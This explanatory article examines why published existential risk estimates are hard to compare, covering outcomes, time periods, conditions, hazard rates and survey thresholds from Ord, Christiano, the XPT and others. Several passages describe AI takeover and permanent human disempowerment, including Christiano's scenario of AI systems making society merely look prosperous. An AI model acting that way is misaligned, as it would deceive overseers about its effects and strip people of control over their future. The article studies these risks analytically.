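# Why published existential risk figures for AI and other threats are hard to compare: time periods, outcomes and conditions

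## What a risk figure has to specify

Existential risk researchers study events that could end the human species or permanently ruin its prospects. They write mostly about nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence. Since the 1990s, philosophers, scientists and forecasters have estimated the probabilities of such events. There are no past catastrophes on this scale to count, so they base their estimates on expert judgement, models or the record of smaller disasters.

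Extinction is the end of the human species. Unrecoverable collapse is a loss of civilisation from which the survivors never recover. Existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, including through extinction, unrecoverable collapse or a permanently bad future in which people are still alive.

Readers usually see these estimates as bare percentages. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next 100 years at about 1 in 6, and the risk from AI alone at about 1 in 10. Willard Wells put the risk of extinction at 0.3–0.4% a year in 2009. The philosopher John Leslie wrote in 1996 that humanity's chance of avoiding extinction for five centuries was perhaps as high as 70%, which leaves a risk of at least 30%. The astronomer Martin Rees gave our present civilisation no better than even odds of lasting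 to the end of this century. An informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford had a median estimate of 5% for extinction by superintelligent AI before 2100. Aird (2020) compiled all of these estimates in a public spreadsheet while working with the research group Convergence Analysis.

Rees's figure is the largest and Wells's by far the smallest, but ranking them by size is misleading because they cover different periods and outcomes. Wells's figure is for a single year. If the yearly risk stayed the same for a century, it would come to about 30%, well above Ord's total, and for a narrower outcome. On the same assumption, Leslie's 30% comes to about 7% per century. Leslie's published figure is almost a hundred times the size of Wells's, yet Wells's implies about four times as much risk over the same period. Rees's 50% should not be ranked with the others because it covers the fall of civilisation,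 which could happen without the species dying out.

### Five things to state

An estimate can be compared with others only if its author states the outcome, the period, any condition the number depends on, the cause the author assigns to the outcome, and the date of the estimate.

A risk figure can change greatly depending on which outcome it covers. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, quote a 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong that gives two figures for most threats. The first is for "infinite impact", meaning that everyone dies or that civilisation collapses into great suffering and does not recover. The second is for the "infinite threshold", meaning an event that could set off a chain of events leading to infinite impact. For nuclear war in the next 100 years, the report gives 0.005% for the impact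 and 5% for the threshold. For a global pandemic, it gives 0.0001% and 5%. Both figures in each pair have the same authors, date and period, but they differ by a factor of 1,000 for nuclear war and 50,000 for a pandemic.

Even a direct rebuttal can estimate a different outcome from the figure it disputes. James Fodor answered Ord's estimate of about 3% for engineered pandemics with one of 0.0002%. As Aird points out, Fodor was estimating extinction and Ord existential catastrophe. Part of the 15,000-fold gap comes from that difference, but we can't tell how much from the two figures alone.

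Time periods vary just as much. For nuclear war, Rowe and Beard list a 90% confidence range of 0.001% to 7% a year for an accidental war between the United States and Russia, and a 10% risk of nuclear war over the next century. They also list a 61% chance of nuclear war over the first 66 years of the nuclear age, which was calculated after those years had passed. These are also all probabilities of war, and Rowe and Beard warn that only some nuclear wars would cause a nuclear winter, the source of most of the existential risk.

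Conditions are easier to miss, because authors often leave them in the surrounding text. *xrisk questions*, a machine-readable copy of Aird's entries, includes a note that Ord's 1 in 6 already allows for his expectation that people will take these risks more seriously in future. Ord thinks the risk would be about twice as high under business as usual. By contrast, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, generally assume for the estimates they review that people keep reducing each risk about as much as they did when it was estimated. On that assumption, the starting point for Ord's estimate would be about 1 in 3.

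A risk figure also has to specify which causes it counts, and the term "unaligned AI" is ambiguous. Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020) lists five things it might cover, including a system that does not try to obey its operators, an obedient system with a malicious operator, and a system that destabilises nuclear strategy as a by-product of its normal work. Aird could not tell from Ord's book which of these Ord had counted. If Ord counted only some of them, and the rest carry appreciable risk, his estimate for AI of every kind would be higher than the 1 in 10 he gives for unaligned AI.

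The date of an estimate determines when its period begins and what the estimator could have known. Ord's estimate covers the century to 2120, while the 2008 survey covers the 92 years to 2100. In a later essay, Ord distinguishes changes in the risk itself from changes in what we know about it. Efforts to cut emissions lowered the risk from climate change, while new evidence about how strongly temperature responds to emissions showed that the risk had been smaller all along. He also writes that nuclear war seemed a forgotten menace when he wrote his book, but that the chance of one starting has since risen.

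Three 5% entries in the AI part of Aird's spreadsheet show how little a percentage means without these labels. The 2008 survey's figure is for human extinction by 2100 from superintelligent AI. The figure from a 2017 survey of machine learning researchers is for machines that match human abilities having an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as extinction, with no end date. The third figure, also with no end date, is for existential catastrophe that AI causes through "adversarial optimization against humans only". It is Aird's reading of some remarks by the AI researcher Rohin Shah, and Aird notes that Shah may not have meant them very literally.

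### Probability over a period, hazard rate, survival

Suppose a bridge that is standing at the start of any year has a 10% chance of collapsing during that year. That 10% is its hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. The bridge's survival probability, the chance that it is still standing, is 90% after one year and 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, after two. The probability that it collapses within the two years is therefore 19%. This is less than 20% because there is a 10% chance that the bridge will already have collapsed before the second year begins.

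The probability of an event over a period does not determine its probability in each year. A bridge with a 10% chance of collapsing each year has a 19% chance of collapsing within two years, but so does a bridge that is safe this year and faces a single flood next year with a 19% chance of destroying it. Wells's 0.3–0.4% is a hazard rate. Ord's 1 in 10 for AI is a probability over a century, and on its own it does not show whether the risk is spread across the century or concentrated in a few years.

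Some of the disagreement in the literature comes from different assumptions about how risk is spread over time. Beard and colleagues discuss the doomsday argument, which infers how long humanity is likely to last from our own position in human history. It has produced estimates as different as a chance below 2.5% that humanity will not survive another 5,100 years and a 20% chance that it will not survive the next century. Beard and colleagues attribute the difference partly to some users assuming that risk is constant over time while others assume that it rises and falls.

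*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) adds experts' forecasts of 5.1% for extinction and 25% for transformative AI by 2100 to get 30.1%, and derives a yearly survival probability of 99.54%. "Survival" here means that neither event occurs that year, so a year in which transformative AI arrived would not count as survived, even if humanity stayed alive and benefited greatly.

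### Ord's table and the collections

Ord's estimates are the most widely quoted of all, and they come as a table. Every line is a probability of existential catastrophe within 100 years. The main lines are these:

| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
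| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-caused risks | 1 in 50 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

Ord warns that each number "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". The risk from AI could therefore be anywhere from about 3% to 30% and the risk from engineered pandemics from about 1% to 10%, so their order could be reversed. AI would still rank above nuclear war, though the hundredfold gap between them could shrink to about elevenfold. Aird found a factor of 3 surprisingly confident, because he thought uncertainty spanning orders of magnitude may be appropriate for this subject.

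Three linked collections place numbers like Ord's beside those of other authors. Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 claims about 13 kinds of hazard. Aird combined their material with estimates from elsewhere, including Ord's. CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, presents the database on its website, and the collection now includes conditional estimates, such as the chance that a full-scale nuclear war would end human potential if it occurred. (CSER uses "hazard" for an event that could cause harm, which is a different thing from a hazard rate.)

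The compilers acknowledge the limits of their lists. Aird writes that "most estimates within each category are not of exactly the same thing", and that it is often hard to be sure what an author was estimating. Beard and colleagues caution that some of the studies they cover concern extinction, others a global catastrophe or the collapse of civilisation, and others specify no severity. CSER advises researchers not to repeat the estimates as facts, and not to combine them without carefully reviewing how they might interact.

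A version of Aird's spreadsheet dated 20 May 2020 converts eight estimates of total risk into risks per century, with a mean of 18.2% and a median of 17.6%. Both are close to Ord's 17%, but they are not independent support for it, because his estimate is one of the eight and, as Aird warns, many of the estimators had probably seen one another's numbers. The estimates also cover different outcomes, including extinction (Leslie), the survival of civilisation (Rees) and what another author called "global catastrophic risk", so 18.2% is not the probability of any single event.

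Some entries are not probabilities of an event. AI researcher Paul Christiano's 10%, listed a few lines below Ord's 10%, is the amount by which a failure to align AI reduces the expected value of the future. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change uses a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the century. Rowe and Beard explain that Stern needed a number to set a discount rate, the rate at which an economic calculation shrinks future benefits, and picked one his audience would not find too low.

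Even the collections of published estimates are inconsistent about time periods, probabilities and outcomes. Rowe and Beard list Pamlin and Armstrong's 0.01% estimate for climate change as covering 200 years, while Aird lists it as covering 100. For Pamlin and Armstrong's synthetic biology estimate, Rowe and Beard give 0.01% and Aird gives 0.0001%. Rowe and Beard also report that a survey of AI experts gave a mean of 18% for extinction, but the survey question they reproduce words the option as "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

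Some risk figures would still disagree even if they specified the same time period, outcome and conditions. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that a laboratory accident in influenza research starts a pandemic. The estimates differ by more than seven orders of magnitude, although both came from the same simple model.

### What happens in quotation

In Ord's table, the same outcome and period apply to every line, so a writer who quotes one line has to restate both, as some do. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) included both in its headline, with the phrase "existential catastrophe within 100 years". *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) reports a one-in-ten chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the coming century.

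Others replace "existential catastrophe" with extinction. One example is *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, a statistical critique by Stern (2023), who is the data scientist Steven Stern, not the economist. Its headline makes this substitution and also changes Ord's next 100 years to "this century". Stern's opening paragraph uses the correct term, but he later presents Ord's estimates for asteroids, climate change and AI as chances of extinction. He also compares the asteroid estimate with another author's 1 in 300 million for an extinction-level impact.

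A table in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* by Metta, Chang and colleagues (2024) presents Ord's figures for AI, engineered pandemics, climate change and nuclear war as chances of "actually causing human extinction" within 100 years. The period is correct, but Ord's figures also cover the loss of human potential without extinction. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) describes the outcome correctly in a table, which lists Ord's 3% for an engineered pandemic that kills all humans "or human potential", but its text calls the same figure a 3% chance of extinction.

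Specialists also use "existential risk" and "extinction risk" interchangeably. In *Extinction of the human species*, a peer-reviewed review, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) distinguishes the two but says he may use either term, since he will discuss only the existential scenarios that relate to extinction. This shorthand is reasonable until he discusses biological weapons. He reports that two researchers consider full human extinction extremely unlikely, "although" Ord estimates the risk as high as 1 in 30. The word "although" implies that they disagree, but Ord's estimate is for existential catastrophe, which includes outcomes short of extinction, so both statements could be true.

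Reading an existential risk figure as an extinction figure can only overstate the probability of extinction, because existential catastrophes include extinction along with other outcomes. Ord's 1 in 10 is therefore the highest probability of extinction from AI that his view allows. The table does not show how much lower his own estimate of extinction would be. The difference may be small for an asteroid but could be large for AI, because Ord concentrates on a scenario in which a system seizes control of the future, and that could happen with many people still alive.

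## Extinction, collapse and loss of control as different outcomes

Most definitions of existential catastrophe go back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who set out to formalise it in 2002. In his 2013 version, an existential risk threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Ord's definition mentions only lost potential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, treats the two definitions as essentially equivalent, because an extinct species has no potential left.

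*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) sets out Bostrom's four classes of existential catastrophe. In the first, humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity, which is roughly the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature. The second covers permanent collapse, repeated collapse and stagnation alike, because in each case humanity survives but never reaches maturity. In the third, humanity reaches maturity in an irredeemably flawed form, and in the fourth it reaches maturity but is later ruined.

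Bostrom's list has no separate class for loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats it as a distinct outcome, permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over the course of civilisation and has no realistic way to regain it. People could survive and even live comfortably. Handing decisions to machines would not by itself count as permanent disempowerment, because people might still be able to take those decisions back.

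Other definitions are based on damage rather than potential. A 10% catastrophe is an event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* quotes an economic threshold that Bostrom himself has used, a fall of more than 50% in world output lasting over a decade.

| Outcome | Deaths it requires | Permanent? | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
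| Extinction | Everyone | Yes | Yes, unless humans leave successors of comparable worth |
| Unrecoverable collapse | None by definition, but usually a great many | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent disempowerment | None | Yes | Usually, depending on what the new rulers do |
| 10% catastrophe | More than 10% of people within five years | No | Only if it leads to a permanent loss |
| World output halved for a decade | None by definition | No | Only if it leads to a permanent loss |

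The exception for extinction matters mainly for AI, because nuclear war and pandemics would leave no successor to humanity. Greaves points out that if *Homo sapiens* evolved into something else, or gave way to other beings with the same intelligence and capacity for wellbeing, the species would be gone but this need not be a catastrophe. The essay *Are existential risks just about humanity* likewise refers to the potential of humanity "or its 'descendants'". Someone who expects AI systems to replace us, and thinks they would be worthy successors, could consistently give human extinction a higher probability than existential catastrophe. An existential risk figure is an upper limit on the probability of extinction only for people who rule out extinction without existential catastrophe.

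### Why there is no single scale

These outcomes do not form a single scale that runs from a catastrophe killing 10% of people, through collapse, to extinction.

An enormous death toll is not necessarily an existential catastrophe. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) proposed a new definition of existential catastrophe based on expected value. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader suggested the Toba supervolcano as a past example, saying it left about 1,000 breeding pairs of humans. Another doubted that humanity had lost most of its expected future as a result. The size of the bottleneck and Toba's part in it are disputed, but if the account is right, our ancestors survived a death toll far above any 10% threshold and went on to populate the planet. Some surveys count a population below 5,000 as extinction, a definition this bottleneck may have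 met even though humanity recovered.

Permanent disempowerment can happen without any deaths. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano describes a world that people gradually lose control of. They get richer for a while, and educated people disagree in good faith about whether things are going well. States that try to slow the process fall behind economically and militarily. This outcome ranks below extinction and collapse by number of deaths, but it could come close to extinction by how much of the future is lost.

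So the probability of a 10% catastrophe does not put a ceiling on the probability of an existential catastrophe.

### What Greaves's definition has to settle

Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, examines the choices involved in defining existential catastrophe. Extinction alone is too narrow for her purposes. She also wants to include a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a small population at subsistence level with no return of advanced civilisation, a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, and climate change that permanently cuts the number of people Earth can support.

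Greaves therefore looks at how much value an event destroys, which can be judged either afterwards or in advance. Judged afterwards, an existential catastrophe is an event that caused the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Helping someone across the road could then count as one, because it affects, through a chain of small accidents, which people are later born, and one of them might found a permanent world dictatorship. Greaves finds this strange, though not clearly wrong.

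Judged in advance, an existential catastrophe is an event that greatly lowers the *expected* value of the future, which is the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities. Let E be the expected value before the event, E<sub>C</sub> the expected value if the event happens, and E<sub>X</sub> the expected value if humanity went painlessly extinct straight away. The event is an existential catastrophe if

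E − E<sub>C</sub> > α (E − E<sub>X</sub>)

where α is whatever fraction we decide to call large. Greaves suggests that 90% would be reasonable, and so would 50%. If immediate extinction is worth 0 and the future is now worth 100, an event that brings it down to 30 is an existential catastrophe at α = 50% and is not one at α = 90%.

These choices can change a forecaster's estimate a great deal even when her beliefs about the world stay the same. Suppose she gives a 10% chance that a world dictatorship takes power this century. If it does, she thinks there is a 60% chance it will be permanent, which would be as bad as extinction, and a 40% chance it will soon fall and do no lasting harm. She sees no other dangers. A takeover would then destroy about 57% of the future's expected value. If α is 50%, every takeover counts as an existential catastrophe, and she should report a risk of 10%. If α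 is 90%, no takeover counts, and she should report zero. If she judges afterwards, only dictatorships that turn out to be permanent count, and she should report 6%.

The term "potential" has the same problem. It could mean the value of the best future that remains possible. Greaves objects with the example of a dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best future is still possible, so humanity has lost no potential in this sense, although it has lost nearly everything it could reasonably expect. "Potential" could also mean how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could, but this leaves out catastrophes, such as dictatorships, in which the problem is that humanity can't act well. She concludes that "potential", properly understood, is equivalent to expected value.

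Her preferred definition is the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value, based on the evidence available to whoever is judging. The word "permanent" excludes a case she admits is unrealistic, in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of tortured people this century and life returns to normal after 2200.

### Scoring a permanent loss

Permanence makes these forecasts very hard to check. If a survey asks for the probability of unrecoverable collapse by 2100, an observer in 2100 could see that civilisation had fallen, but not that it would never recover, because recovery might take a thousand years. Extinction is much easier to define in observable terms, although nobody would be left to observe it. Ord's estimates are also hard to check because he dates slow catastrophes, such as climate change, by the point of no return, which could pass decades before anyone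 could see the result.

More evidence might not show whether a catastrophe is permanent. Greaves imagines a totalitarian takeover in which powerful AI has made the regime impossible to remove, but only its inner circle knows this. A resistance movement forms, and everyone else may spend their lives reasonably hoping to overthrow the dictators. Anyone who scored a forecast on the public evidence would conclude that it did not show a permanent catastrophe.

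Judging the loss in advance removes the need to wait, because a scorer can ask how good the future looks on present evidence. But the scoring then becomes another forecast, and two scorers with different evidence can reach different verdicts. Expectations can also collapse without anything getting worse, as they would if the resistance in Greaves's example discovered the truth about the regime. Greaves therefore counts only the drop in expected value that an event would cause, not the drop that comes from learning bad news.

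Disempowerment forecasts are also hard to score because, in Christiano's scenario, the AI systems work towards easily measured goals, including making society look prosperous. The economic statistics someone might use to check the forecast would therefore be especially untrustworthy.

Forecasts of death tolls, population counts and economic output can be scored, because someone can measure these quantities within a few years. But such forecasts are not about the permanent loss that worries existential risk researchers.

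### Lost expected value is a different unit

Some estimates give the size of a loss rather than the probability of an event. One example is Paul Christiano's 10% for a failure to align AI, which by his definition means a failure to build systems that try to do what we want. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, recorded in August 2019, he first called the figure "10% doominess" and, when asked, confirmed that he meant a change in expected value. He also said that he had made the number up and that it left out most of the other things people worry about with AI.

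A 10% loss of expected value can correspond to many different probabilities of existential catastrophe. It could come from a 10% chance of losing all of the future's value, a 20% chance of losing half, or the certainty of losing a tenth. If an existential catastrophe means losing at least half of that value, its probability is 10% in the first case, 20% in the second and zero in the third.

Even these conversions assume that AI is equally likely to go wrong in good futures and poor ones. Suppose instead that two kinds of world are equally likely. In one, the future is worth 90 and AI is no danger. In the other, the future would be worth only 10 for reasons unrelated to AI, and AI is certain to destroy it. Without the AI failures, the expected value would be 50. The probability of an AI catastrophe is 50%, but the failures reduce the expected value by only 5, or 10%.

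Readers of the Alignment Newsletter, which summarised Christiano's interview, raised this problem. One of them compared it to falling from a 90-storey building. Most of the expected value is in the worlds where there happens to be a net, even though in nearly all the worlds you die. Another wanted summaries to make clear that Christiano was talking about "value-conditioned probabilities", and a third objected to calling such a thing a probability at all. The third reader has a point, because most people who see "10%" will take it as the chance that something happens.​

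In an interview with Filan (2021) for the AXRP podcast, Christiano put the loss of the future's value at 10% or 20% and confirmed that this already allowed for the chance that alignment succeeds. He thought the worst possible failure would lose close to 100% of that value, though it would probably be "not literally as bad" as a barren Earth. If every failure were that complete, and equally likely in good and poor futures, his figure would imply a probability of failure of about 10–20%. He did not say that every failure would be that complete, and if some were milder, the implied probability would be higher.

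Measuring risk as lost expected value has the advantage of not requiring a clear line between drastic and moderate losses, which Christiano told Filan he did not have. Losses measured this way also compound. Seven separate 10% losses leave about 48% of the original value, which is why he argued that few things can each cause a loss that large.

### What each definition leaves out, by cause

When Filan asked what a bad AI future would look like, Christiano described people as a small minority in a world run by machines. That could end in violence, especially if people tried to turn the machines off. But his default picture was closer to a rich man whose subordinates accept his instructions but never carry them out. A definition of existential risk limited to extinction would not count that future.

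Christiano's later numbers suggest how much this could matter. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* reproduces the breakdown he gave in 2023. He put the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%, made up of three parts:

- 22% for an AI takeover, with most humans dying because of a takeover in 11%
- 9% for most humans dying in other ways, such as a more destructive war
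- 15% for other permanent mistakes, such as a lasting dystopia or unwise commitments

Scenarios in which most humans die account for only 20 of Christiano's 46 percentage points. His probability of extinction over those ten years is therefore at most 20%, so an extinction-only definition removes at least 26 points, more than half of the total. It probably removes more, since "most humans" is not everyone. Christiano blurs this distinction by describing the 9% once as the chance that most humans die and once as an "extinction probability". These are one researcher's guesses, and others may expect takeovers to be deadlier.

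Nuclear war and pandemics do their damage by killing people, so the existential risk they pose apart from extinction is mainly the case Greaves describes, in which the survivors never rebuild. If someone thinks a nuclear war would almost certainly leave survivors, nearly all of their existential risk estimate may come from outcomes other than extinction, a larger share than in Christiano's estimate for AI.

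Almost every route from nuclear war or a pandemic to a ruined future passes through mass death, so the probability of that future is roughly the chance of mass death multiplied by the chance that the survivors never recover. People can dispute the chance of non-recovery, but they know they need to estimate it. Similarly, Pamlin and Armstrong's two figures for nuclear war differ by a factor of a thousand, which implies that one in a thousand of the wars that could lead to infinite impact does so. Some routes don't involve mass death, such as a war that ends in permanent tyranny, but they also depend on what happens after the initial catastrophe.

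An existential catastrophe caused by AI may not involve mass death. Neither the extinction figure nor the 10% catastrophe figure includes a bloodless takeover, and adjusting for the chance of recovery can't add it back. Switching from existential catastrophe to a 10% catastrophe can therefore move the estimates for different causes in opposite directions. The estimates for nuclear war and pandemics gain all the disasters from which humanity would recover. The AI estimate gains some of those too, but loses takeovers that kill few or no people.

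### Whose idea of a ruined future?

If broad definitions affect AI figures more than figures for other threats, the size of the AI figures may depend on the values of the people who wrote the definitions. Cremer and Kemp argue that the standard definitions depend on an unrepresentative outlook that combines the hope of moving beyond human biology, the aim of maximising total wellbeing and an overriding concern for the distant future. Under Bostrom's typology, extinction in a nuclear war is an existential catastrophe, and so is a sustainable and fair society that lasts a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom has also written that permanently ruling out the transformation of human nature may be an existential catastrophe. Many people would consider neither that society nor that restriction catastrophic.

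Goff (2025) notes that any definition of a "flawed" future is necessarily subjective. *Endgame Philosophy* argues that genocide fits Bostrom's wording, because its perpetrators seek to remake the human condition permanently, and asks why he did not build this into his philosophy. This subjectivity matters most for AI because AI could bring about so many of the futures people disagree over. Two forecasters who agree that digital minds will replace us could still give opposite answers about existential risk if only one of them thinks this would be a triumph.

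The objection is a good reason to distrust a single broad figure, but not to count only extinction. Leaving out a permanent loss of self-government also involves a judgement about what matters, and people disagree about how bad extinction would be. Greaves observes that some views in population ethics do not make premature extinction enormously bad, and that some people think it would be good for other animals. She expects that even people with these views would regard some other outcomes, such as a permanent totalitarian takeover, as existential catastrophes.

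Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of either. Researchers can do the same for disempowerment. People can assess whether humans can still make and reverse the decisions that shape their civilisation without agreeing on what a good future looks like. The word "meaningful" in Sienicki and Sienicki's definition still requires some judgement, since a ruling AI might leave people in charge of some things and not others, but deciding whether a future is flawed requires much more.

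In Christiano's breakdown, the contested part is mostly the 15% for dystopias, unwise commitments and similar mistakes. Excluding it leaves 31%, of which 11 percentage points are takeovers that leave most people alive. Counting only extinction would therefore remove more than a third of that 31%.

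## How far estimates fall as the death toll required rises

Surveys that ask the same people about several death tolls come close to isolating how much an estimate depends on the outcome. One of the most thorough is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022.

### Two thresholds in the XPT

Roughly half of the XPT's 169 participants were experts in fields relevant to existential risk, and the rest were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accuracy on short-term questions. Participants made individual forecasts and refined them in teams, with prizes for good written arguments. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers also asked participants to predict one another's answers and rewarded those who came closest. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and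 colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion changed few minds and left both groups roughly where they had started.

For each cause, participants gave one probability for a 10% catastrophe and another for extinction, which the XPT defined as a population below 5,000. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these superforecaster medians for 2100:

| Cause | 10% catastrophe | Extinction | Catastrophe ÷ extinction |
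|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | about 6 |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | about 54 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 80 |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | about 550 |
| Other natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% | about 12 |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% | about 9 |

The XPT's superforecasters gave extinction a lower probability than the death of a tenth of humanity, by a factor of about six for AI and about 550 for natural pathogens. They thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity but less likely to cause extinction. The XPT's AI experts gave 12% for a catastrophe caused by AI and 3% for extinction caused by AI, a drop of only a factor of four.

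The figures in the two pathogen rows, 80 and 550, come from questions asked once, in a separate survey after the tournament. The institute's funders worried that a long public discussion of pathogens could spread dangerous information, so the organisers kept those questions out of the tournament. Most participants replied to the survey, but they had not debated their answers in teams, which is a reason to trust these figures less than the 6 and the 54.

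Dividing one median by another can also produce a ratio that no individual forecaster would give. Suppose three forecasters give 1%, 2% and 10% for a catastrophe and, in the same order, 0.5%, 0.01% and 0.1% for extinction. The median falls from 2% to 0.1%, a factor of 20, but the forecasters' own estimates fall by factors of 2, 200 and 100. The ratios in the table are also calculated from group medians, so they may not match any individual superforecaster's view.

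### Where experts and superforecasters part

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that, across all causes, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The experts' figure was therefore about twice as high for catastrophe and six times as high for extinction.

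The experts and superforecasters disagree more about extinction than about catastrophe because they also differ on how often a catastrophe would end in extinction. Dividing each group's median estimate for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives about 30% for the experts and about 11% for the superforecasters. Part of that difference could reflect the mix of causes, because AI makes up more of the experts' risk and both groups expect an AI catastrophe to be unusually deadly.

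For AI alone, the two groups agree much more about how deadly a catastrophe would be. The AI experts' figures imply that 25% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, against 18% for superforecasters. But the experts' probability of an AI catastrophe is nearly six times the superforecasters'. Most of their disagreement about extinction from AI is therefore about whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity.

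Even people who know these results well can attach a figure to the wrong outcome. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, recalls the XPT's figures for extinction from AI as 6% for AI experts and 1% for superforecasters, but those are the figures for extinction from any cause.

The experts were not a representative sample of their fields. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute announcement pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where existential risk is a common concern, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half the experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute found that the two groups were about equally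 accurate on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. But accuracy on short-term questions may be weak evidence of how well either group can judge whether anyone would survive an unprecedented catastrophe.

### The 2008 Oxford survey

The survey behind the 5% estimate for extinction by superintelligent AI had three thresholds. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked conference participants for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. These were the medians:

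| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | 1 billion ÷ extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 2 |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 7.5 |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 5 |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 10 |
| Biggest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 2 |
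| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 100 |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | about 33 |

(Molecular nanotechnology would build things by placing individual atoms and molecules. It was a more prominent worry in 2008 than it is now.)

A billion deaths was about 15% of the world's population in 2008, so that column is the nearest to the XPT's 10% catastrophe. Among the causes both surveys cover, the fall from there to extinction is again smallest for AI and largest for natural pandemics. The falls in the XPT are five to six times as steep for AI, nuclear war and natural pandemics, and 16 times as steep for engineered pandemics. The estimate for nuclear war fell further than the one for engineered pandemics in 2008, but less far in the XPT.

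The AI row fits a view of AI as an all-or-nothing danger. Taken literally, it means that superintelligent AI would never kill a billion people without killing everyone, but it is unlikely that every respondent believed exactly that. People tend to answer in round numbers, and two medians can match even when few individuals gave the same figure for both outcomes.

The wording of the survey's rows also affects how far the estimates fall. The rows for wars, nuclear terrorism and AI cover everyone killed up to 2100, so many small wars could add up to a million deaths. The rows for pandemics and nanotech accidents cover only the single biggest event. Adding up deaths across events makes the lower thresholds easier to reach but doesn't affect the estimates for extinction, so estimates in the war rows fall further than they would if those rows covered only the deadliest single war.

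Sandberg and Bostrom warn readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, but some people who skipped a question may have meant zero. If respondents were more likely to skip a question to mean zero when asked about extinction than about a million deaths, the extinction medians are too high and the estimates actually fell more steeply.

### How hard the last survivors are to kill

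The chance of extinction, like the chance of unrecoverable collapse, depends on a catastrophe and on what happens to the survivors. For one forecaster and one cause,

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction, given the catastrophe)

This holds as long as extinction would involve a 10% catastrophe, as nearly any extinction before 2100 would. The extinction figure is lower than the catastrophe figure by a factor of 1 divided by the last term. A forecaster who thinks one nuclear catastrophe in 50 would end in extinction will give an extinction figure 50 times lower than her catastrophe figure, however likely she thinks nuclear war is.

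The XPT's thresholds for catastrophe and extinction are far apart. In a world of 8 billion people, a catastrophe requires 800 million deaths, or 10% of the population, while extinction requires that fewer than 5,000 people survive. A disease that killed 999 of every 1,000 people would still leave 8 million survivors, 1,600 times the extinction threshold.

Hadshar quotes at length from the XPT teams' summaries of their arguments on AI. Several teams emphasized people in remote places. One noted that the Sahara has about two million inhabitants and that around ten thousand people belong to uncontacted groups. Another argued that nuclear weapons or pathogens could kill most of humanity by striking crowded cities, but that isolated groups would become increasingly hard to eradicate.

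A third team wrote that a single uncontacted tribe in full isolation would be enough for humanity to survive the worst possible bioweapon. Even if that is true, the outcome could still count as extinction in the XPT, because a single tribe could easily have fewer than 5,000 members. The deadline can have the opposite effect, counting a doomed species as a surviving one. Some participants thought that even after a nuclear war that doomed humanity, stored resources could keep 5,000 people alive until 2100.

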